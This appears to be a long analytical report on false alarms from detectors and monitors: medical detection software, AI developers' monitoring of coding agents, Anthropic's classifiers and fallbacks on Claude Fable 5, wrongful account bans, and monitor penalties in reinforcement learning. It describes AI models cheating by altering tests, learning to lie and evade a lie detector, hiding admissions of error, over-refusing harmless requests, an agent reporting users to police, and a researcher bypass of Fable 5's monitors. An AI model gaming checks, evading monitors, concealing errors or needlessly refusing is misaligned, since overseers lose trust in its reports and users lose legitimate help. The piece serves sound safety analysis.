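The best evidence that false alarms can cancel the benefit of a good detector comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles an adenoma, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,047 patients at a hospital center in Seoul. Eight experienced doctors worked sometimes without software and sometimes with one of two systems. Both systems had found all 80 growths in a set of test videos, but system A made 3.3 false detections a minute and system B made 1.2.

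| | No software | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of video frames | – | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients with only insignificant growths removed, among those with any removal | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, doctors using system B found adenomas in 11% more patients than doctors without software (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). The slightly lower detection rate with system A could easily be due to chance. The increase in needless removals was a clearer harm, with system A raising their rate by 26% (6% to 49%). But doctors using system A found an average of 0.83 adenomas per patient, compared with 0.75 for doctors without software, so the study does not establish that system A was worse overall than no software.

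Chung and colleagues suggest a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make doctors pay less attention to real ones. Most of the difference in false alarms between the systems came from boxes that appeared for 0.1 to 1 second, long enough to distract. System A's test had 117 of these and system B's had 11. However, the study did not measure attention. It also assigned patients by examination room rather than at random, the doctors knew when they had software, and the two systems differed in their training data as well as in their false alarms.

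*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* looked for fatigue more directly, by comparing procedures earlier and later in a doctor's day. In 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, doctors with software found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones. Without software, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%. The software's benefit disappeared in later procedures, but doctors using it still did about as well as those without it.

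Detection software helps doctors more in some studies than in others. Chung and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 33 randomized trials in which software raised the detection rate by 24%. A later trial in everyday practice, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, found almost no difference among 497 patients (38.4% compared with 37.7%). A detector's accuracy on test videos is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a doctor, and the same is likely true of a monitor whose alarms go to an engineer.

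### How AI developers sort their own alarms

OpenAI keeps the number of alarms that reach people very low. Its internal coding agents triggered roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alarms over five months, many of them staged, which is about seven a day. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, that is just over an hour of work a day. The company's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams investigate them, according to LLMBase.

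That workload is manageable, but the count does not measure what share of the unstaged alarms were right. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor also reviewed sessions only after they had ended, within 30 minutes. People could investigate what an agent had done and keep it from happening again, but they could not stop the original action.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a later system with four automated layers before the human response: probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Such layers can make a queue manageable. One extra layer as selective as the second stage of Anthropic's monitor would cut the imaginary company's 418 alarms to 36, of which 16 would be real problems. A single reviewer could barely get through them, with no spare time for bursts of alarms. The extra layer would also filter out two more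 real problems a day, which no person would ever see.

### Getting better decisions from reviewers

Fewer alarms give a reviewer more time for each one, but what the reviewer is asked to approve also matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those users may want a different design, so the gap does not prove that they read plans more carefully. Still, one question about a plan to reorganize a folder gives the user a better chance to object than thirty questions about single commands.

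A reviewer also needs information that the monitor lacked. Mozannar and Sontag's method allows for this, since the person may have access to facts that the model doesn't. If an agent is about to delete a folder that contains a junction to a second folder, a prompt showing only the command gives the user no more information than the monitor had. A prompt that lists the affected files, including the photographs in the second folder, lets the user spot the mistake. It should also quote the instruction that the agent took as permission, because misread permission caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. More evidence takes longer to read, so a developer has to allow for the extra time when planning the queue.

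Pausing an action during review matters most when the action can't be undone. The reviewer can then prevent a deletion instead of only recording it afterward, and the agent can often continue with other parts of the task in the meantime. The software also needs a rule for when no reviewer answers. If it lets the action go ahead after a time limit, not answering has the same effect as approving.

Developers can measure all of this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the queue, as Anthropic's vendor did, along with ordinary actions that a reviewer should approve. The results give u and k for each reviewer and kind of case, and learning to defer requires the same data. With fifty planted problems, developers could estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell a useful reviewer from one who approves nearly everything.

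Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A user who reviews one important change to a familiar system may do much better than a paid tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session, but the study of testers did not measure that kind of review.

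## Choosing a response that does little harm when the alarm is false

Some false alarms will get past any threshold, second monitor or human reviewer. A developer can still limit the damage by choosing a response with a low h, the harm done when the alarm is false. A lower h also lowers the break-even precision, so the system can act on weaker evidence and stop more real problems.

### When stopping is not the safe choice

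Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a state that does little harm. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose makes the train stop. The safe state isn't always so obvious. When the power fails, a fire exit should unlock so that people can get out, but a bank vault should stay locked.

A developer has to decide whether a system should carry on or stop when its monitor crashes or gives no verdict. Software engineers call these options failing open and failing closed. Claude Code fails closed, so its false blocks rose sharply when Claude Opus 5.5 refused to act as its monitor.

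When the monitor returns no verdict, the best available estimate of the danger is the base rate. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, blocking everything is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous action does more than 999 times as much good as stopping a harmless one does harm. That may be true of commands that delete databases but not of commands that read files, so a developer can make deletions fail closed (blocked) and reads fail open (allowed). Failing open gives attackers a reason to crash the monitor, so the actions that arrive while it is down may be more dangerous than usual.

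When an alarm goes off in the middle of a task, stopping the agent can be the most harmful response. Suppose an agent is migrating an online shop's million customer records to a new database. It takes the shop offline, copies the records in batches, and deletes each batch from the old database after copying it. After the last batch, it connects the shop to the new database and brings it back online. If a false alarm halts the agent after 600,000 records, the shop stays offline with its customer records split between two databases. Connecting the shop to either one would lock out at least 400,000 customers.

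Suppose that stopping a faulty migration gains 20 units of value, while stopping a sound one loses 1 unit before it starts and 50 units halfway through. For stopping to break even, about 5% of alarms must be correct before the migration starts and about 71% halfway through. The check that stops a migration most readily should therefore run before it starts.

The developer can also change the task so that stopping does less harm. If the agent leaves the old database untouched until the new one has passed its tests, a halt before then only causes a delay. Many databases also support transactions, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. If neither is practical, the system can let the agent continue to the next point where stopping is safe, as long as a real problem wouldn't do too much damage in the meantime.

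### What makes a wrong response less harmful

The harm from a wrong response depends on how much it disrupts, how long it lasts and what damage remains afterward. If d is the damage per day, T the number of days until someone ends the response and k the permanent damage, then

h = dT + k.

A reversible response keeps k small, and a narrow one, such as blocking a single command instead of closing an account, keeps d small. Telling the affected people and letting them appeal shortens T, because they are often the first to know that an alarm is false.

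Suppose a wrongful suspension does 1 unit of harm each day until it is reversed, plus 2 units of permanent harm, and a correct suspension does 10 units of good. If appeals take three days, the total harm h from a wrongful suspension is 5, and more than a third of suspensions must be correct for suspending to do more good than harm. If appeals take sixty days, h is 62 and more than 86% must be correct.

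### Warn, pause or revoke

The response should also be proportionate to the evidence. Suppose a system can respond to an alarm about an agent in three ways, with these invented values:

- A warning gains 1 if something is wrong and costs 0.1 if nothing is.
- Pausing the agent gains 6 or costs 2.
- Revoking its access gains 10 or costs 20.

If the probability of a real problem is p, each response is worth pb − (1 − p)h on average, where b is its benefit if the problem is real and h is its harm if the alarm is false.

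| Probability of a real problem | Warn | Pause | Revoke | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −1.6 | −18.5 | Do nothing |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | −0.4 | −14 | Warn |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | −5 | Pause |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 5.2 | 7 | Revoke |

To find where one response overtakes another, the developer applies the break-even rule to the extra gain and the extra harm. Moving from a milder response (b₁, h₁) to a harsher one (b₂, h₂) is worthwhile if

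p > (h₂ − h₁) / [(b₂ − b₁) + (h₂ − h₁)].

Here the system should warn at probabilities above 0.09, pause above 0.28 and revoke access above 0.82. Revoking becomes better than doing nothing at 0.67, but pausing is better than revoking until 0.82. At 0.75, revoking is worth 2.5 and pausing is worth 4. A developer who compares revoking only with doing nothing will revoke access between 0.67 and 0.82, where pausing would be better.

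Making the harshest response easier to undo changes these thresholds. If a fast appeal cuts the harm of wrongly revoking access from 20 to 6, revoking becomes the best choice above 0.5 instead of 0.82. But the gain might shrink if some attackers win their appeals.

These thresholds work only if the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, because an overconfident monitor would revoke access when a pause would do better.

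### A weaker model instead of a refusal

When Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it chose a mild response to flagged requests. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with added monitors called classifiers. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one.

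When a monitor raised an alarm in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of the monitored model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this "fallback" occurred in less than 5% of sessions. Programs that used the monitored model through Anthropic's API got a refusal with a reason, unless their developers had turned on fallbacks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

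The harm from a false alarm depends on the baseline. If the baseline is Fable 5 without monitors, the user lost the difference in quality between Fable 5 and the fallback model. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative was to have only Opus 4.8, because Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 unguarded. On that view, a user who got a fallback was about as well off as before the release.

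Anthropic deliberately set the monitors to block some requests that were probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says that with it, the monitors miss fewer harmful requests, and someone who finds a small gap in them is likely to reach only harmless material.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost every request at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that useful research can look dangerous. For example, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. Refining the monitors first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

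In August, Anthropic introduced a more precise biology monitor. The company had rewritten the rules for what to block, consulted experts and retrained the monitor on new examples. In its own tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new monitor still generally caught dangerous requests but did not publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them than before.

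Anthropic might not count some of the remaining fallbacks as errors. It defines a false positive as an alarm on material outside the blocked topics, so an alarm on a vaccine researcher's virology question counts as correct even if nothing is wrong. Interpreting the request better may not help, because an attacker could send the same words. Anthropic addresses this by checking who is asking, through a program that gives verified life science organizations looser safeguards.

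Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its monitors, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the method exposed no ability unique to the new ones. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new monitor that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic's account is right, every user lost access for up to 19 days because of a report about one minor bypass.

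### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a monitor for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or software used to train them. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Its methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and applying a small amount of extra training.

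Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore the terms.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for the secrecy. If the response is visible, attackers can reword a request until the notice disappears. To withstand this, a visible monitor has to block a wider range of requests, which means more false alarms and more work before release. Anthropic thought a hidden monitor could be narrower.

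Critics protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to refuse openly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

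Some of these objections are to the restriction itself and would apply even if it were visible. Because it was secret, a researcher who got a weakened answer might also conclude that an idea had failed and abandon it. Nobody could appeal, and Anthropic would get no complaints to help it find false alarms, so the duration of the response in the formula for h could be indefinite.

Mowshowitz added that secrecy also harms people whose requests never trigger the monitor, because they can't be sure they didn't trigger it. He argued that openly downgrading 0.3% of requests would do less harm than secretly downgrading 0.03% and leaving people worried about 3%. Assuming a secret downgrade does as much harm as an open one, his comparison holds when worrying about a request does more than 9% as much harm as a downgrade. He also pointed out that every AI company already limits some of its models' answers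 in ways users can't see, usually through training.

Anthropic apologized the day after the release and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Requests about frontier model development now fall back visibly to an Opus model. The company warned of more false alarms while it improved the visible monitor.

In the original system card, Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. The revised card no longer contains this estimate. Mowshowitz reports that many users on social media insisted the true share was much higher, but he cites no measurement. Even if the estimate was accurate, it would not have shown how many alarms were false, because it only forecast how many requests would raise an alarm.

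A small share of all traffic can be a large share of a few customers' traffic. Anthropic expected the effect to fall mostly on fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If it fell entirely on 0.1% of organizations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. Organizations that build frontier models probably send much more traffic than average, which would make that share smaller.

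### Trouble for outside evaluators

Even visible fallbacks make a model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that outside evaluators of Fable 5 had to search logs to find out which model had done the work, because Claude Code recorded a change of model in a separate log and not in the answer.

Fable 5's score then depended on how testers counted refused questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave it 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, which put it in second place. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th. On the company's overall index, where few questions touched blocked topics, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

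The first score measures what a user gets with fallbacks turned on, and the second measures what a user gets without them. Neither measures what Fable 5 can do in biology, which an outside safety researcher might most want to know. Anthropic can also adjust its monitors at any time, so a later test of the same model may give a different result. A hidden safeguard would have been worse for evaluators, because they would have had no record to help them tell a weakened answer from an ordinary failure.

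### How fallbacks work on later models

Fable 5.1, which followed in September 2026, also uses visible fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees which model answered and can switch back, edit the message or report a mistake. Users who don't want a weaker model to answer can have the conversation pause instead.

A false alarm still affects more than a single request. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the monitor again. The monitors also check files, web pages and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, even when the alarm is false. The company says this discourages coordinated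 attacks, and that as of September its false-positive rates were lowest in those categories.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar monitors for biology and frontier model development on Claude Opus 5.5, a less powerful model, also with fallbacks to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the Opus models' internal reasoning get an outright refusal instead.

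### Bans that were wide and hard to reverse

Discord, a chat platform, had planned a mild response to possible false alarms. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and staff are supposed to review any match before the company acts. In Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the company explains that the software should only have paused a user's uploads during the review. A bug banned the account instead and kept the ban in place when it should have ended automatically.

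The harmless images included chessboards and screenshots of the game Minecraft. One user said Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). The bug began in May 2026, and Discord acknowledged it publicly in July.

Discord gave two slightly different counts of the accounts it mistakenly banned. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* reports that Discord's technology chief gave figures of about 8,000 since May and 200 more over one weekend, or about 8,200 in total. The company's support team gave 8,200 plus the 200, which would make 8,400. Discord said it had restored every account, but a note that users attached to its post disputed this.

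The response had become much harsher, though the monitor was no less accurate than before. With the invented values for an agent, an alarm with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.4 if it triggers a pause and −11 if it revokes access. A fail-safe version of Discord's design would let each restriction expire after a few days unless a reviewer renewed it. If the review process broke, innocent users would then get their accounts back, but some real offenders could also upload again.

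The weakness at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was in its appeals process. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting on Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the business's accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. A week later it rejected Hanson's appeal and allowed no further review. Meta had announced that month that AI would make more of the decisions about both bans and appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review.

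An appeal corrects a mistake only if the reviewer doesn't repeat it. Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. A reviewer who independently gets 5% of such cases wrong would leave 50 people banned. An automated reviewer that repeats 80% of the first system's errors would leave 800 banned.

In another case, Meta misidentified the problem. It deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so the right remedy was to return them to Rodney. She got them back only after the New York Times intervened.

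Meta says that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about, so those cases are poor evidence about the newer tools. But Meta's percentages don't establish that the newer tools wrongly ban fewer people. Suppose staff catch 230 violations, miss 80 and wrongly ban 20 people, which makes 100 mistakes. A tool that catches 253, misses 57 and wrongly bans 30 would match both of Meta's figures but wrongly ban 50% more people. To judge Meta's claim, outsiders would need separate counts of misses and wrongful bans, and the number of accounts that staff and tools each reviewed.

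A mistaken suspension by Google shows why the scope of a response matters. On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, the company's coding agent. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI tools. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports Google's reply that its systems for detecting account hijacking had suspended the account by mistake, and that the suspension was unrelated to AI use. For misuse of Antigravity or Google's Gemini models, the company says it normally warns the user before disabling only that service.

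Noah had his account back within a day, but his post had reached millions of people and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to help. Most people have only an appeal form. Losing a Google account can also cut off the email address a person needs to reset other passwords, so they may lose access to services that Google doesn't run. Google plans to let more people recover accounts by text message, which would shorten a wrongful suspension, but the suspension would still cover the whole account.

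Another developer, Ed Andersen, described how a freeze on one Google service affected others. After he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone, Google froze his payments account. This stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the program that pays creators. Andersen did not say that he had lost his whole account. He argued that Google should block only the service with the problem.

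### Models that report their users

An AI model can monitor the people it works for. An agent that keeps a company's books might find payments that look like fraud, and if it can send email, it could report them to the police.

Because fraud is rare, most such reports would be wrong. If 100 of a million companies are committing fraud, agents that recognize 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspect one honest company in a thousand will report 90 guilty companies and about 1,000 innocent ones. Many of the innocent companies might have an explanation, such as a loan between two subsidiaries, in documents the agents never saw.

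The harm from a false report is also hard to limit. The agent can't withdraw what the police have already read, and the company may not learn of the accusation until an investigation begins. Someone who wanted to harm a rival could plant false records for the rival's agent to find. Copies of the same model may also misread the same kind of unusual but legal transaction at many companies at once.

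Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how the company wants its models to behave, favors milder responses. The version published in January 2026 allows Claude to raise concerns, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle, but tells Claude to rule it out for now because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no established way to handle such reports.

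If the agent asks about a suspicious payment, an honest bookkeeper loses a minute. Declining to continue does more harm, but the company can give the work to someone else. Either response may warn a guilty user, who can then hide the evidence or finish the fraud without the agent. One correct report to the police about a planned mass killing might outweigh eleven false ones, which is the strongest case against ruling out reports altogether.

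A company can reduce the conflict by giving its agents a designated internal channel, such as a compliance office. The constitution allows Claude to use a channel that someone with the proper authority has approved. An investigator there could check the other documents before accusing anyone, and the report would not have to go to the person who made the payment. This would not help if the people who run the channel were committing the fraud.

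## When alarms are used to train the model

A wrong block or suspension affects one task or one person, and somebody can usually reverse it. A false alarm used in training changes the model, so it affects every later use. Suppose false alarms teach a model to refuse one harmless request in a hundred. If it gets ten million harmless requests a day, it will needlessly refuse 100,000 of them. Changing the monitor's threshold won't stop these refusals, because the model has already learned to refuse.

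In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. To turn an alarm into a penalty, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any attempt the monitor flags.

Suppose a coding model makes four attempts at a task. Two solve it honestly, one fails, and one cheats by altering the tests. The grader checks only whether the tests pass, so it gives 0 to the failure and 1 to the other three. The monitor misses the cheating. The table shows each reward minus the group's average, which is roughly how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt.

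| Attempt | No alarms | False alarm on solution A, penalty of 1 | Solution A left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution A | +0.25 | −0.50 | – |
| Honest solution B | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Failure | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Cheating | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

When the monitor misses cheating, the cheating keeps its reward and becomes more common, just as honest work does. The false alarm makes this worse by lowering the average reward, which doubles the encouragement for cheating. Leaving the doubtful attempt out of training changes the least, but it still alters what the model learns from. If the monitor's results on security work are often uncertain, for example, the model will get less practice at that work.

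### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a model can either behave well or misbehave. Misbehavior earns an extra reward g, and each alarm costs λ. The monitor flags misbehavior at the hit rate t and good behavior at the false-alarm rate f. On average, misbehavior changes the reward by g − λt and good behavior changes it by −λf. Training favors good behavior only if

λ(t − f) > g.

With g = 0.5, λ = 1, t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the left side is 0.4 and the condition fails. Misbehavior loses 0.1 on average and good behavior loses 0.2, so training still favors misbehavior. Without the false alarms, good behavior would lose nothing, and training would favor it. Raising the penalty λ above 1.25 would have the same effect.

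The base rate doesn't appear in this condition, because training compares two ways of doing the same task. A monitor whose alarms are mostly wrong in everyday use could therefore give a useful training signal. In the example, the monitor cuts the advantage of misbehavior from 0.5 to 0.1, which is better than no monitor but not enough. A monitor makes the training signal worse only if it flags good behavior more often than misbehavior.

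*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives a similar condition for tasks that have no honest solution. A fine on top of the lost reward eliminates a form of cheating only if the fine, multiplied by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, exceeds what that cheating would otherwise still earn. In one example where the cheating was hard to detect, the fine had to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

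### Penalizing admissions of error

A monitor can easily flag good behavior more often than bad behavior when the good behavior is admitting a mistake. Suppose a model has made an error, and a monitor that looks for signs of trouble flags 50% of the cases where the model reports it and 20% of the cases where it says nothing. With a penalty of 1 per flag, the average penalty is 0.5 for reporting and 0.2 for silence, so the model learns to stay silent. A larger penalty makes it learn this faster. With no monitor, the model would have no reason to prefer either.

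Ordinary grading can have a similar effect. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with models that often admitted failing at arithmetic puzzles, then rewarded them only for solving the puzzles. When some attempts at a puzzle succeed and others fail, training discourages everything in the failed attempts, including the words that admit failure. This pressure worked against admissions in all 517 groups of attempts where it applied. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, exempting those words from this pressure raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average.

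Despite this pressure, 20 runs of the same procedure produced ten models that admitted more failures than the starting model and ten that admitted fewer. The share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, while the share of puzzles solved ranged only from 34% to 49%. Feng and colleagues made the results more consistent by penalizing drift from the starting model on failed attempts, but their smaller models then solved fewer puzzles.

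Hochberg analyzes another remedy, rewarding the model for reporting that a task is impossible. The developer checks some of the reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. Suppose a report earns 0.6, the developer checks half of them, solving a task earns 0.7 (1 minus 0.3 for the effort), and cheating earns 0.4 after penalties. If the model thinks there is a 10% chance that a task is impossible, honest work earns 0.63 on average and a report earns 0.33. At 80%, honest work earns 0.14 and a report earns 0.54. Cheating is never the best choice, but at 80% it would be if reports weren't rewarded. This assumes that the checks are always right. If they rejected true reports, the model would again be penalized for honesty.

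### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested alarms in training on 65,000 invented conversations. Each contains a user's question about something in the model's instructions, such as a log of an embarrassing incident, with one truthful answer and one lie. The detector was a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Simulated raters preferred lies, but a careful reviewer examined every answer the detector flagged. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1.

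In the two-action formula, g is 1 and λ is 3. The reviewer clears the false alarms, so f is zero, and honesty should earn more reward than lying if the detector catches more than a third of lies. But when the model learned from its own attempts with GRPO, more than 85% of its answers were lies if the hit rate was below about 75%. The formula treats the hit rate, t, as fixed, but training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the misbehavior that survives tends to be what the monitor misses.

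When the detector's hit rate was 95%, one GRPO model lied in only 8% of its answers. A stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also reduced lying when the detector caught about 70% of lies. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic hit rates. The main comparison is between better and worse detectors, so it doesn't show that a weak detector was worse than none. Even without a detector, raters who prefer lies would probably have taught the model to lie.

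In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave skipped the review and penalized every flagged answer, including truthful ones. With 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would save 48,600 reviews. The results were similar until the hit rate passed 90%, when lying became more common again. Catching over 99% of lies meant falsely flagging more than 10% of truthful answers. The simple formula doesn't predict this increase, since at those rates truthful answers would earn about 0.8 on average and lies about −0.97. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the training process extra information about how the detector worked. The increase may also be due to chance, because one model in the results was unusually deceptive.

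### Which errors hurt learning most

More evidence comes from verifiers, which check whether a model's answers to math or coding problems are right. A rejection is the verifier's alarm, so rejecting a right answer is a false alarm and accepting a wrong one is a miss. Researchers who study verifiers call the false alarm a false negative and the miss a false positive, because they count acceptance as the positive result.

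Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that the direction of learning depends on whether t − f is positive. This is the two-action condition with g = 0, because a wrong answer earns nothing extra. They then trained a model on Python problems, changing the verifier's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of test problems.

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | t − f | Problems solved after training |
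|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training with a verifier that rejected 70% of right answers was still better than no training, but training with one slightly worse than chance nearly destroyed the model's ability. At the same t − f, misses did a little more harm than false alarms. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite in smaller models on school math. False alarms lowered accuracy faster, and more attempts per problem did not close the gap. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score was 0.896 with 50% of right answers rejected and 5% of wrong ones accepted, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. That difference comes from single runs, and the paper draws no general conclusion about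 which error is worse.

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately flawed verifiers. When a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", learning stalled below its normal level. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

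False alarms that followed a pattern mostly delayed learning, but they also changed harmless behavior. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. But the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

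### Correcting the training signal

One remedy is to recheck rejected answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based math checker rejected were right. Many differed from the answer key only in wording or format. Such errors slow learning because the model learns nothing from a problem if the checker rejects every attempt. Early in training, the checker rejected every attempt on about half of the problems, but the model had actually failed every attempt on only about 35%. Adding a small language model to recheck the rejections raised scores by up to 10% on problems that were hard to verify. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study doesn't report how often this second check accepts wrong answers.

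A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can also correct the rewards. If right answers should earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a verifier that rejects a fraction t of wrong answers and a fraction f of right ones gives wrong answers an average of 1 − t and right answers an average of 1 − f. Subtracting 1 − t from each reward and dividing the result by t − f restores the averages to 0 and 1. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −1. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.

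*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction based on estimated error rates to the training method. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in math and 1.5 in coding, but it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any right answer. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes, and that nobody has tested either correction on errors a model can learn to exploit.

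Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it on every tenth step fixed most of the stalled learning, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. For misbehavior, the nearest equivalent would be careful human review of a sample of attempts.

### Learning to refuse harmless requests

The two-action model can be extended with a third action, refusing. If a refusal never raises an alarm, training favors refusing a harmless request whenever the average penalty from false alarms, λf, is greater than the reward for helping. In the earlier example, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 makes good behavior better than misbehavior by 0.3. But false alarms then reduce the average reward for a helpful answer by 0.4, so the model learns to refuse harmless requests when the reward for helping is less than 0.4.

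Models can learn to refuse too much even if the training labels are right. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training on harmful requests paired with refusals. After this training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rates for requests that only sounded toxic rose above 20%. A smaller model's probability of refusing an ordinary request reached about 10% during training.

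*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless wording in harmful examples. A model trained to refuse "step-by-step instructions for making a bomb" might also refuse harmless requests for "step-by-step instructions". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that the refusal sentence in the training answers also contributes, separately from the explanation that follows it. Neither study measures the effect of a monitor's false alarms, but false alarms would add more harmless wording to the examples a model learns to avoid, most often from people whose work already looks suspicious.

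### Which monitors to keep out of training

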